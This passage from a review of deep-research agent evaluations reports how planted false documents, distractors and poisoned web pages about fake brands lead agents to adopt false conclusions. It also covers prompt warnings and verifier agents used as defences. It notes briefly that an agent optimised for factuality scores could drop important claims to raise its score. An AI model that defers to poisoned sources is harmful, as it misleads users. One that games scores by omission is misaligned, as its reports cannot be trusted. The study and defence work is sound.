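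The kind of distractor seems to explain much of the gap. Every agent was relatively good at avoiding irrelevant documents and documents about the wrong entity. Every agent had the most trouble with documents that contradict the past data, even though there were equal numbers of each kind. Codex cited 78% of these contradicting documents at least once. The distractors in *DRBench* are all irrelevant documents, so its high scores give little indication of how an agent would handle a document that is on the right subject but wrong.

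In one task, the agent had to forecast the electricity use of a house that stood empty until a renovation ended early on October 13. People then moved in, and electricity use rose permanently. The distractors offered other explanations, including new meter software, a storm and tests of security lights. Codex found the real explanation, but its 18 pieces of evidence also included the storm, the security lights and a period of meter calibration. It also described electricity use as still rising, although the increase was permanent according to the supporting documents. A forecaster who believed Codex might predict that electricity use would keep rising instead of staying constant at a higher level.

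Distractors can make forecasts based on an agent's research less accurate than forecasts made with no documents. A forecasting model based on Gemini had an average error of 0.341 with no documents and 0.253 with a correct description of the circumstances. Its error was 0.599 with evidence from DRBench's agent, and 0.336 with evidence from Codex, almost the same as with no documents.

Tang and colleagues then removed the distractors and unsupported claims from Codex's evidence on a subset of the tasks. This closed roughly half the gap between forecasts made with Codex's original evidence and those made with perfect evidence. The other half presumably came from facts Codex never found. The filter used the benchmark's own labels, which an agent wouldn't have, so the result shows the potential benefit of better judgement but not how to achieve it.

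### Adding and removing distractors

To test how the amount of unhelpful material affects agents, Xie and colleagues built collections of five sizes, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Every size includes the same supportive pages. The number of distractor pages grows in proportion to the collection, and noise pages fill the rest. The largest collections contain about 465 web pages on average.

The agents also received files from the user, such as PDFs, images and videos, which stayed the same at every collection size. If large collections simply overwhelmed the agents, the agents should have found fewer facts in the user's files as well.

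| Model | Recall from web pages, 64,000 tokens | Recall from web pages, 512,000 tokens | Recall from user's files, 64,000 tokens | Recall from user's files, 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 41.8% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 53.1% | 42.1% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.7% | 30.8% | 43.9% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.7% | 28.8% | 37.4% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.9% | 29.2% | 40.7% | 41.3% |
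| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23.2% | 23.5% | 30.9% | 34.1% |

Recall from the user's files stayed about the same or rose slightly. Recall from the web pages fell for five of the six models, so the extra pages seem to have made the right page harder to find but not to have disrupted the rest of the agents' work. The drop was largest for the best models, probably because the weaker ones had already missed most of the evidence in the smaller collection.

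Claude Sonnet 4's factual accuracy fell by only about five percentage points, but its citation coverage, the share of necessary documents it cited, fell from 64.7% to 48.5%. A user who checked the citations in one of its reports would find little wrong and might not realize how much the report had missed.

The size test can't show whether distractor pages or noise pages harmed performance, because both increase together. To separate the two effects, Xie and colleagues took 20 tasks, mostly with collections of 128,000 tokens, and removed the distractor pages. All the models they tested did significantly better. When the researchers removed the supportive pages instead, the agents did about as badly as they did with no web pages at all. The distractor and noise pages therefore contained almost nothing that helped answer the questions, which is good evidence that the labels are right.

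The improvement could still have two causes. Without the distractor pages, the agents had no outdated or inaccurate information to rely on, but they may also have had fewer pages to search. Replacing the distractor pages with noise pages of the same total length would show how much of the harm came from misleading content.

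## Testing whether an agent adopts a false conclusion

The grocery report's wrong deadline hardly affects its scores. Including the deadline even raises the factuality score under *DRBench*'s rule, from 56% (five of nine claims) to 60%, because the memo supports it. The report still scores 87.5% for distractor avoidance, because the deadline is only one of eight distractor facts. Both scores are averages, so they can stay high even when a report gets its most important conclusion wrong.

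Researchers plant a misleading document, one that supports a false answer to the question, and check whether the agent adopts that answer. Agents seem to find misleading documents harder to reject than irrelevant ones. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the agents' search tool with a language model that wrote a new document for each query. DR-Tulu, an open deep-research model, answered 33.8% of the questions wrongly when every document was irrelevant and 59.1% when every document was relevant but false.

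### The paired test

An agent that answers wrongly after reading a false document might have got the question wrong anyway. To check for this, researchers use a paired test, in which they run the agent on the same task with and without the false document and keep all the true documents available both times. For the grocery chain, both runs would include web pages with the 2028 deadline, but only one would include the memo. If the agent answers 2028 without the memo and 2026 with it, the memo is the likely cause.

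The test works best with questions that the model can't answer from memory, because a model that already knows the answer can ignore a false document without being good at judging evidence. GPT-5 mini correctly answered 60% of the questions Rousseau and colleagues took from HotpotQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, even though every document it retrieved was false. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions depend much more on searching, accuracy fell almost to zero.

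For questions with short answers, the main measure is conditional deference:

- conditional deference = tasks solved without the false document but answered with its false value once it is added / tasks solved without the false document

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without false documents. With false documents added, it gives the planted answer on 60 of those 80 tasks, a different wrong answer on 5 and the right answer on 15. Its conditional deference is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The 5 different wrong answers lower its accuracy but don't count as deference.

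A long report can mention a false conclusion without accepting it, so it needs a different measure:

- false-conclusion adoption rate = reports that endorse the planted false conclusion as their own / all completed reports

The grocery report would count as adopting the false conclusion because it presents January 20, 2026 as the deadline, but a report that cited the memo only to reject it would not.

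### One false summary against two chains of records

*DRNoise* (2026) applies the paired test to 100 questions about invented business records. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on March 31, 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document gives the answer, Brindle Components, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate expiry dates and delivery times. A second chain of records, from the accounts department and the delivery gate, leads to the same answer. For the second run, the researchers add a short trade-press article that names Orison Fabrication instead.

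Every task has two chains of true records and one false summary. The 100 tasks are split evenly among ten kinds, such as choosing a date, ranking candidates or adding up costs. The agents could search up to 100 times, and each search returned extracts from five documents. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy without the false summary | Accuracy with it | Conditional deference |
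|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The accuracy of the four stronger models fell by 66 to 88 percentage points, mostly because they switched to the planted answer. Qwen3-32B lost only about 7 points, but it answered few questions correctly to begin with. Accuracy without the false summaries was a poor predictor of how well a model resisted them. MiMo and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without them, but MiMo switched to the planted answer much more often.

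The result also held for MiroFlow, a different research agent running on GPT-5.4, which fell from 70% to 22%. It held outside the yes-or-no tasks too, where any wrong answer matches the planted one. In one GPT-5.4 run, conditional deference was at least 87% on the other tasks.

### What the agents did with the evidence

In that GPT-5.4 run, the agent solved 81 tasks without the false summaries and 12 with them, and it switched to the planted answer on 68.

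The agent retrieved the false summary and at least one true record on all 100 tasks. But it searched less than it did without the false summaries, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain of records on only 16 tasks instead of 45. Incomplete chains can't fully explain the result, because without the false summaries the agent solved 81 tasks despite retrieving a complete chain on only 45. When it lacked a complete chain, it may have combined parts of both chains or guessed well from partial evidence.

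Three of the failures show different mistakes:

- The agent had to find a code name. It stopped after two searches, when the records it had seen were consistent with both the true name and the false one.
- The agent had to find a branch whose battery storage was online in June. It chose the planted branch, although it had retrieved a record listing that branch's battery as under maintenance.
- The agent had to find a supplier that was never late. It retrieved enough records to identify the right supplier, and twice retrieved a record of the planted supplier delivering 36 minutes late. After nine searches, it still chose the planted supplier.

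More searching might have helped in the first case, but in the other two the agent already had the evidence against its answer. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate different failures, so the cases don't show how common each failure is.

The researchers then changed the instructions or the evidence and tested GPT-5.4 again with the false summaries.

| Change | Tasks solved out of 100 | Conditional deference |
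|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
| Instruction to cite at least two records | 64 | 21.0% |
| A report stating the true answer replaces one chain | 63 | 35.8% |
| The agent receives all the records without searching | 91 | 8.0% |

The general instruction helped only a little. The two specific instructions worked much better, but both warn the agent about summaries that state an answer directly, which is the kind of false document this test uses. A user who doesn't know what kind to expect would probably write something closer to the general instruction.

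GPT-5.4 could usually work out the answer when given all the records at once. The 91 tasks it solved this way must include at least 59 of the 68 on which it had switched to the planted answer. Most of its failures therefore came from how it gathered and compared evidence during the search.

### How stopping early produces false answers

*DRNoise* also includes a mathematical model of an agent that stops too soon. Suppose the agent has read a false claim and needs m more checks to disprove it. Before each check, there is a probability s that it stops and gives the false answer. If it completes every check, it gives the right answer. Then:

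- chance of a false answer = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

Suppose the grocery agent has read the memo and needs three checks to establish that the deadline has moved. If it has a 20% chance of stopping before each check, it completes all three about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and gives the wrong deadline the other 49%.

Under the model's assumptions, the same agent without the memo has no ready-made answer to accept, so it keeps searching and always finds the right one. An agent can therefore have perfect accuracy in the clean test and still be wrong about half the time when a false document is present. Raising the search limit wouldn't help, because the agent stops before reaching it.

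Small changes in the stopping probability greatly affect how often the agent gives a false answer. With a 5% chance of stopping before each of three checks, it gives a false answer 14% of the time. With a 20% chance and six checks, it does so 74% of the time. Searches can also fail to find the next piece of evidence, so the agent has to decide more often whether to continue. With a 20% chance of stopping and three checks, the false-answer rate rises from 49% to 70% if each search succeeds only half the time, even with no limit on searches.

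Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real agent. The simple formula also leaves out cases where an agent disproves a false claim and adopts it anyway, as GPT-5.4 did with the late supplier. A fuller version includes a separate probability for that mistake.

Some experimental evidence suggests that false documents end searches early. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added reworded copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages and tested several small search agents. Three of the agents reached the passage containing the true answer in 53% to 72% of runs with one copy, but in only 20% to 31% with eight, because the copies filled the top search results and the agents stopped after one or two searches.

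With eight copies, conditional deference was 25% to 34% when these agents had retrieved the true passage and 70% to 85% when they hadn't. Some of this gap may exist because the true passage is easier to find for easier questions. Yang and colleagues also trained agents to keep looking for the original evidence. This lowered conditional deference with eight copies to between 29% and 31%, whereas other agents switched answers on 58% to 73% of the questions they could otherwise answer.

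*DRNoise* and *EchoSpec* both score a single short answer. Agents might do better when writing a report, where they can present conflicting figures, explain which one is more reliable or leave the matter open.

### False conclusions in full reports

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested reports on the 100 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench*. Their system, MisKnow-Agent, chose a false conclusion for each task and wrote documents supporting it. In one chemistry task, the false conclusion was that a simulation program had a new feature that solved the user's problem. People checked all 100 conclusions against official records, primary sources or peer-reviewed research and confirmed they were false.

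The researchers then added these documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. A grader judged whether each report endorsed the false conclusion. It agreed with human judges on 99.7% of 300 reports, with a kappa of 0.993. Deciding whether a report endorses one known conclusion seems much easier than checking every claim in the report.

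Without false documents, none of the reports adopted the false conclusions. With one false document, the average adoption rate across the six combinations of agent and model was 54.7%. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. The absence of adoptions without false documents was expected, because an agent was unlikely to invent such specific conclusions by chance, but it confirms that the planted documents caused the adoptions.

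Extra documents had a larger effect in *EchoSpec* than in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, perhaps because the *EchoSpec* agents saw only three passages per search, so a few copies could push out the true evidence. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested received ten results per search by default.

Adoption depended much more on when the false documents entered the research than on how many there were. The next table shows adoption rates with up to three documents.

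| When the documents appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| After the last search, just before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

An agent that reads a false document early may later find evidence against it or lose it among its notes. If the agent reads the document just before writing, neither can happen because the research is over. WebThinker did much better than DeerFlow when the document came at the start but slightly worse when it came at the end, so its early advantage probably came from its later research and note-taking, not from better judgement while writing.

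An agent can also have a low adoption rate because it never finds the false document. Zhu and colleagues separate the two possibilities:

- adoption rate = share of tasks on which the agent retrieves a false document × share of those tasks on which it adopts the conclusion

Running on Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker retrieved a false document on 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion on 76% of those, for an overall adoption rate of 55%. DeerFlow retrieved one on 94% of tasks and adopted its conclusion on 81% of those, for an overall rate of 76%. Most of the 21-point gap therefore came from how often the agents retrieved a false document. With Qwen3.5-397B, both agents retrieved one on nearly every task, and the 10-point gap in their overall rates came from how often they then adopted its conclusion.

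### Source, format and Gemini's results

MisKnow-Agent presented false conclusions in papers attributed to publishers with high, medium or low apparent authority. It also presented the same conclusions as papers, blogs, news articles or social media posts, all attributed to publishers with high apparent authority. Each test used up to three documents.

| Type of document | Open-source agents, average | Gemini Deep Research |
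|---|---|---|
| High authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

The open-source agents trusted low-authority sources somewhat less but still adopted their conclusions in nearly half of the reports. Gemini's adoption rate fell much further, from 54% to 8%, which shows that an agent can use information about a source well.

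Gemini's results aren't directly comparable with the others. The researchers couldn't insert documents into its web searches, so they supplied them as local files and left its web search on. An agent may reasonably assume that files from a user are relevant and trustworthy. Gemini's adoption rate also depended more on the number of documents, rising from 27% with one to 54% with three.

The position of the false documents in the search results hardly affected how often the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion. The average adoption rate was 66.2% when these documents came first and 64.5% when they came last.

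### Why warnings and checks help only partly

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified and to base important conclusions on primary or independent sources. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected it. The table shows the range across the three models.

| Defence | Adoption rate |
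|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37% to 57% |
| Second agent after the research | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

Using both defences together worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, however, the combination gave a rate of 62%, higher than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same material as the first, including the false documents, so it may have found them again and taken them as confirmation.

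The models could recognize the false documents when that was their only task. Before the experiments, five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five judged misleading. The agents later ran on three of these five models, so each agent's model had already rejected the documents whose conclusions the agent adopted while doing research. The unanimous judgments don't measure how well models detect false documents in general, because the researchers revised or discarded any document that a model accepted.

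*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a similar gap with statistics. Models read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes supported its figure with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error far too small for a survey of 2,400 people. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time it reviewed the claim alone. In the full conversation, it moved its estimate towards the source's figure about as far as when the statistics were valid.

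Stronger warnings reduced this trust but also made models rely less on good evidence. Pradhan and Goley measured influence on a scale from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it adopts the disputed source's figure. A checklist naming the exact flaws to look for lowered the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also lowered the influence of valid statistics from 0.68 to 0.50. A test that measures only whether an agent adopts false conclusions would miss the second drop and would give a perfect score to an agent that rejected every source.

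Some newer models have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for product recommendations after adding pages about fake brands to a collection of real web pages. In runs where Claude Opus 4.8 saw a fake brand, it recommended one 30% of the time when the pages only asserted their claims and 52% of the time when they seemed to offer evidence. A warning lowered these rates to 17% and 33%, but hardly changed GPT-5.6 Sol's rates.

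Across all ten models, the warning raised the share of runs in which an agent obtained independent evidence about the fake brand from about 2% to 17%. Agents rarely got this evidence after they had begun to favour the brand. Bi and colleagues found only 23 such cases with the warning, and in 17 of them the agent dropped the brand. Checking may therefore work fairly well when agents do it, though 23 cases are too few to be sure. The result also may not apply to research reports, which are longer and more complex than product recommendations.

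### Are these tests fair?

Trusting a source that looks authoritative is often reasonable, because an agent that checked everything equally would waste time and money. Few people would recalculate a figure in an official audit from the original delivery logs. *AuthorityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge sources, defines a source's authority as how much a reader should trust it by default. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes good judgement as scrutinizing a claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be.

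This objection is strongest when the false document seems to come from a leading institution and the agent finds nothing that contradicts it. Many careful readers would then believe a paper about a new software feature. The 61% adoption rate for high-authority sources is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than the 46% rate for low-authority ones.

The objection is less convincing when the agent trusts a weak source over better evidence. *DRNoise* put the same false answers in official audit reports, trade-press articles and hedged posts on an anonymous forum. GPT-5.4's conditional deference was 83% for the audits, 84% for the articles and still 54% for the forum posts, even though true records contradicted the false answer in every task. An anonymous post needs much more careful checking than an audit, and GPT-5.4 did not adjust its scrutiny nearly enough.

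A second objection is that the tests are artificial. In *DRNoise*, one clear sentence states the false answer, while the true answer is scattered across many records. This difference explains much of the effect, since replacing one chain with a direct true report raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 63. Many real questions are easier because a source states the true answer directly. The new traceability deadline, for example, is on public web pages, so an agent would probably resist the grocery memo more often than it resisted the summaries in *DRNoise*. But even with a direct true report, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it could otherwise solve.

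The tests might also be unfair if even a careful person couldn't find the truth. Shah and Ozgur (2026) checked this in *Synthetic Web* by giving people and models the same tool to search a collection of invented websites. When they put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, while people's accuracy on a sample of 50 questions fell only from 98% to 93%. They told both groups to be sceptical of sources. The human sample was small, but it shows that people could answer most of the questions just by comparing sources.

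GPT-5 used its search and reading tools 6.6 times per question with the false article and 6.5 times without it, so stopping early can't explain all of its errors. In some runs it read several true articles and still gave the false answer.

False documents are also planted outside the laboratory. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and published fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. A conditional deference of 80% applies only when a false document is present, so it doesn't mean that 80% of an agent's ordinary answers are wrong.

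An agent can also reach a false conclusion from true documents. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) gave search agents accurate evidence about a question slightly different from the one asked, and found that they sometimes answered that question instead. The grocery agent might read an accurate page about another food-safety rule and report its deadline as the one for traceability. Instructing the agents to check that the evidence matched the question reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. A paired test that adds only false documents would miss these mistakes.

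## What factuality and distractor scores leave out

Suppose the grocery report had contained only claims 1 to 5. All five are true and supported, and none comes from a distractor, so the report would score 100% on both factuality and distractor avoidance. If the agent deleted claim 1 (60 of the chain's 210 produce suppliers can't yet send lot codes electronically), both scores would stay at 100%, because all four remaining claims would pass.

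The shorter report would mislead the chain. It would give the price of the scanners, one food the rule covers, and two rules about keeping and handing over records. A manager could easily conclude that the chain only has to buy the scanners, even though more than a quarter of its produce suppliers aren't ready.

### Omission and emphasis

An omission is a serious fault when the missing fact would have changed the reader's decision. Leaving out the number of unprepared suppliers would lower insight recall from 50% to 25%, because that number is on the list of needed facts. But recall counts every needed fact equally, so leaving out the scanners' price would lower it just as much. It also doesn't fall when a report omits a fact that the benchmark's creators didn't think of.

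A report can support most of its claims well and still leave out important issues. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes a system that writes reports to help venture capitalists decide which companies deserve a closer look. Two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 of its reports and found 84.2% fully supported and 93.3% at least partly supported. But 14 of the 20 reports needed correcting, and the reviewers found nine important issues the reports hadn't mentioned. They didn't rate how serious each problem was, so some corrections may have been minor.

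Deleting text can raise a factuality score. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three ways to repair 916 answers that a detector had flagged for unsupported content: deleting the suspect claims, replacing them with extracts from the sources, and rewriting them. Deletion reduced the measured rate of unsupported content the most, whichever of three model families did the grading, while rewriting kept the most content. The study did not measure which answers were most useful to readers. An agent trained only to raise its factuality score could learn to drop any claim that is hard to support, including the most important ones.

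A report can also include the decisive fact but give it too little weight. If the five-claim report spent two pages on record-keeping and mentioned the suppliers in a footnote, its scores for factuality, distractor avoidance and insight recall wouldn't change. Graders split a report into separate claims and ignore their order and how much space each one gets.

Zhan and colleagues found that agents favour information that many passages repeat, which may make them prone to this fault. The chain's supplier survey is a single file, but dozens of web pages explain which records the rule requires.

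A report can also leave out conflicting evidence. Suppose a second survey had found only 20 unprepared suppliers. A report that cited just the first survey would pass every check of its claims, but the reader wouldn't know that the number was in doubt. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a measure called contradiction transparency, which covers whether a report shows where its evidence conflicts. The paper would use it alongside measures of how many claims have a traceable source, whether those sources support the claims, and how much effort a reader needs to check them.

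### Overgeneralisation and faulty inference

A report overgeneralises when it applies a finding more widely than the evidence allows. For example, "The chain's suppliers can't send lot codes electronically" overgeneralises because the survey found this for only 60 of the 210 produce suppliers. A strict grader would reject the sentence, but a lenient one might accept it because the survey does list suppliers that can't send the codes.

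Factuality scores are best at measuring unsupported claims, but only 8 of the 29 corrections to the venture-capital reports in *DealsFlow* removed or replaced such claims. Another 12 qualified claims that were overstated or only partly supported, 6 added important issues the reports had left out, and 3 repaired citations.

A faulty inference is a conclusion that doesn't follow from the facts given for it, even if those facts are all true. For example, an agent might combine claims 1 and 5 and conclude that the chain can't give the FDA its records within 24 hours. But the 60 suppliers could send their lot codes on paper, and warehouse staff could type them in when each delivery arrives. A grader that checked the two claims against their sources would find nothing wrong. The conclusion would probably have no citation, so many graders would skip it.

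Calculations can go wrong in the same way. Three of the chain's five warehouses record deliveries on paper, but this doesn't mean that 60% of deliveries are recorded that way. If those three warehouses handled only a fifth of the deliveries, the right figure would be 20%. Neither figure appears in the source, so a grader that only looks for a matching statement can't tell which is right without redoing the calculation.

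### Consulting tasks with built-in traps

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) put traps of this kind into management-consulting tasks. Some traps produce a plausible but wrong number if the agent takes a simple average instead of a weighted one, assumes a default value or skips a footnote. Others imitate ordinary human mistakes, such as tables that use different units or a footnote that contradicts the main text. In one task, a single wrong revenue figure would lead a packaging company to commit about €4.5 billion on a faulty basis.

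The benchmark has 70 tasks, each with two to four files. In 18 of the tasks, 60% to 70% of the material is irrelevant, so the agent also has to avoid distractors.

Each report was graded on yes-or-no checks written for its task, 15 on average. A former consultant also rated it from 0 to 3 on five qualities: the accuracy of its data, its reasoning, its relevance, how correctly it carried out calculations and other operations, and its presentation. A second expert reviewed the grading. A report was acceptable if it passed at least 80% of the checks, averaged at least 2.5 on the ratings and received no zeros.

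| Result | OpenAI o3 Deep Research | Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable reports | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Checks passed, on average | 60.2% | 48.6% | 58.2% |
| Rating for relevance | 2.37 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| Rating for accuracy of data | 1.67 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| Rating for calculations and other operations | 1.53 | 1.17 | 1.46 |
| Reports with calculation errors that affected later results | 37 of 70 | 38 of 70 | 21 of 70 |
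| Reports that missed a trap | 10 of 70 | 24 of 70 | 13 of 70 |

The acceptance rates amount to 11 reports for OpenAI's agent and 9 for each of the others, a difference too small to show which agent is best. In an earlier version of *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, with 42 tasks, Gemini led with 21.4% and the other two had 9.5% each. The low rates for all three agents are a more dependable finding. On 45 of the 70 tasks, none of them produced an acceptable report.

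All three agents got their highest rating for relevance and their lowest for calculations and other operations. They usually addressed the right question but often worked out the answer incorrectly. Presentation was a poor guide to accuracy, since the ratings for presentation and accurate data had a correlation of 0.45, the weakest between any two of the five qualities.

The counts of missed traps and calculation errors are rough. A language model produced them by sorting the experts' written comments into categories, so they would leave out any trap that an expert didn't mention. A simpler program often sorted the same comments into different categories.

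Unread files, rather than bad reasoning, may also explain Claude's 24 missed traps, since an agent can't notice a footnote in a file it hasn't opened. The experts' comments indicated that Claude hadn't read the files for 27 of its 70 reports, compared with 3 for OpenAI's agent and 4 for Gemini.

### Reports that look complete

A report can follow most of the user's instructions and still be inaccurate. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 83.0% for following instructions but only 56.4% for factual accuracy. The instruction-following score is based on a checklist that a language model derives from each request and people verify.

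Instruction-following scores varied much less across the eight models (73% to 89%) than factual accuracy did (42% to 87%). A grader also rated GPT-4.1's analytical depth only about 8 points below Claude Sonnet 4's, although the gap in their accuracy was much larger.

A report can look more complete while using less of the evidence. When Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B live web search on some of the English tasks, its instruction-following score rose from 73.6% to 79.2%, but the share of necessary documents it cited fell from 36.3% to 28.0%.

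The gap was wider in *DiffResearch* (2026), which tests a system built on diffusion language models. These models refine a whole passage of text at once instead of writing it word by word. The reports covered 87.4% of the requested content. But when reviewers sampled 50 important claims from 10 reports, the retrieved evidence fully supported only 14 (28%) and partly supported another 10. The sample is small, but the gap is too large for chance to explain. Recurring faults included extrapolating beyond the evidence.

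Hirsch and colleagues found that AI-Q's report-writing component introduced most of the errors in its reports. A better component might avoid some of these errors, but it couldn't supply a fact that the agent never found.

The model that writes the report also affects its overall quality. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes a research agent built for a shared evaluation of systems that search and write. In tests on 15 topics, changing this model affected the quality score more than any other change. Ten of 12 changes to the rest of the system moved the score by 0.067 points or less, from a baseline of about 2.3. Citations were the weakest part of the reports. One version of the agent scored 0.704 on a checklist covering 30 topics but zero on the criteria for references and citations, though there were only nine of these.

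### Expert checklists and side-by-side comparisons

Expert checklists can catch some faults that factuality scores miss. *DRACO* weights each checklist item, so an expert could give 20 points for the number of unprepared suppliers and 5 for the price of the scanners. Deleting claim 1 would then lose four times as many points as deleting claim 2, whereas either deletion would lower insight recall by the same amount.

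A checklist covers only what its writer anticipated. An expert can list the main facts a report needs, but not every wrong conclusion an agent could draw from them. Checklists also tend to miss bad emphasis, because a fact can meet the same criterion in a footnote as in the opening paragraph.

A checklist derived from the user's request, like the one that Xie and colleagues use to score instruction following, can also miss problems that the user didn't ask about. The grocery chain asked how the rule should change its plans, but it didn't ask about its suppliers' software and might not have known that the software was a problem.

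Comparing two reports can expose an omission that nobody anticipated, but only if one of them includes the missing fact. Wu and colleagues describe, as an example, two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers. One forecasts total demand and shows how the forecast depends on its assumptions, while the other describes groups of consumers with different needs. Each could meet a reasonable checklist, but a reader who saw both would notice what each one lacks.

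Their evaluator uses both methods. It scores each report separately on requirements such as whether the report covers what the user asked for, but it judges reasoning and how well a report brings its findings together only by comparing reports. To compare two reports, it maps how each gets from its evidence to its conclusions and finds the passages where the two differ. This should make faulty inferences easier to spot than checking each claim separately would.

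Wu and colleagues tested whether the evaluator detects changes in quality. They had a coding agent write a better, a worse and an equally good version of each of 40 reports, and people confirmed that the changes had the intended effect. The table compares the full evaluator with a version that scores each report separately on the same points, and with the quality grader from *DeepResearch Bench*.

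| Method | Better versions recognised | Worse versions recognised | Equal versions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluator | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 |
| Same points, each report scored separately | 6 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 29 of 39 |
| *DeepResearch Bench*'s quality grader | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 |

Comparison made it much easier to recognise better reports, but the full evaluator still missed more than half of the worse ones. For someone relying on a report, missing a decline in quality matters more than missing an improvement. The researchers also used these same reports to decide how large a score difference should count as a real change, so the methods would probably do somewhat worse on new reports.

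In the main results, Gemini Deep Research scored 81 out of 100 for doing what the user asked but only 36 for reasoning. The 45-point gap doesn't measure how much of the reasoning was wrong, because the reasoning score depends on how a report compares with the other eight agents' reports. The same report would score higher against weaker competition.

The overall score can hide differences that matter to a particular user. ChatGPT Deep Research narrowly beat Meituan's LongCat overall, but LongCat was 7.8 points ahead for reasoning and 2.5 points behind for evidence. A user who plans to check every source might reasonably prefer LongCat, while one who plans to copy figures straight from the report might prefer ChatGPT. Four of the benchmark's creators also worked on LongCat, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

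## From a benchmark score to reliability on a real task

Suppose the grocery chain is choosing an agent and sees that OpenAI Deep Research scored 83.6% for factuality in *DRBench*. The chain can expect a similarly accurate report on the traceability rule only if five things are true:

- The benchmark's tasks resemble the chain's question.
- The benchmark's documents resemble the ones the agent will find.
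- The researchers tested the same system that the chain will use.
- The average doesn't hide rare but serious errors.
- The grader judged the claims correctly.

Graders misjudge many claims, and correcting a score for this requires good estimates of their error rates. But even with a perfect grader, the other four conditions could fail.

### How typical the tasks are

*DRBench* suits this chain unusually well, because one of its tasks concerns the same rule. But the web pages behind its questions cover only the retail, healthcare and car industries, so a bank or a law firm would have to assume the agent does equally well in its own field. The questions are also short. The model that proposed them was instructed to write one sentence of at most 15 words, while a real request may include a page of background and conditions.

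Benchmark creators also drop questions that users might well ask. Xie and colleagues discarded 105 candidate tasks that lacked a single clear answer and another 75 that were too easy. Agents probably do worse on ambiguous questions and better on easy ones, so the published scores could be higher or lower than agents would get on ordinary work.

Results also vary a lot between tasks in the same benchmark. On the first five tasks in *DRBench*, the GPT-5 agent's factuality was 76%, 50%, 87%, 83% and 76%, averaged over repeated runs. Someone who knew only the overall average of 75% would have overestimated the agent's factuality on the second task by about 25 percentage points.

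### Invented files and saved web pages

Each invented company file in *DRBench* contains at most one needed fact, a statement of 5 to 12 words that includes a number.

Real files are often messier than the benchmark's invented ones. The grocery chain might have three versions of its supplier survey, and the purchasing department might disagree with the warehouse managers about how many suppliers are ready. Reviewers of the invented files looked for such contradictions to remove them. A benchmark task typically has 3 to 16 supporting files, whereas a large company may have hundreds of thousands. An agent's score would probably fall on real files, but nobody has measured by how much.

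The researchers also chose public web pages whose content they expected to stay the same. This keeps the benchmark stable but leaves out facts that change, such as the traceability deadline.

The table gives fuller results from the test in which Xie and colleagues ran two models on some of their English tasks, with saved web pages and with live search.

| Measure | Qwen3-235B, saved pages | Qwen3-235B, live web | Gemini 2.5 Pro, saved pages | Gemini 2.5 Pro, live web |
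|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 59.0% | 60.3% | 76.3% | 75.9% |
| Recall from web pages | 33.2% | 38.5% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
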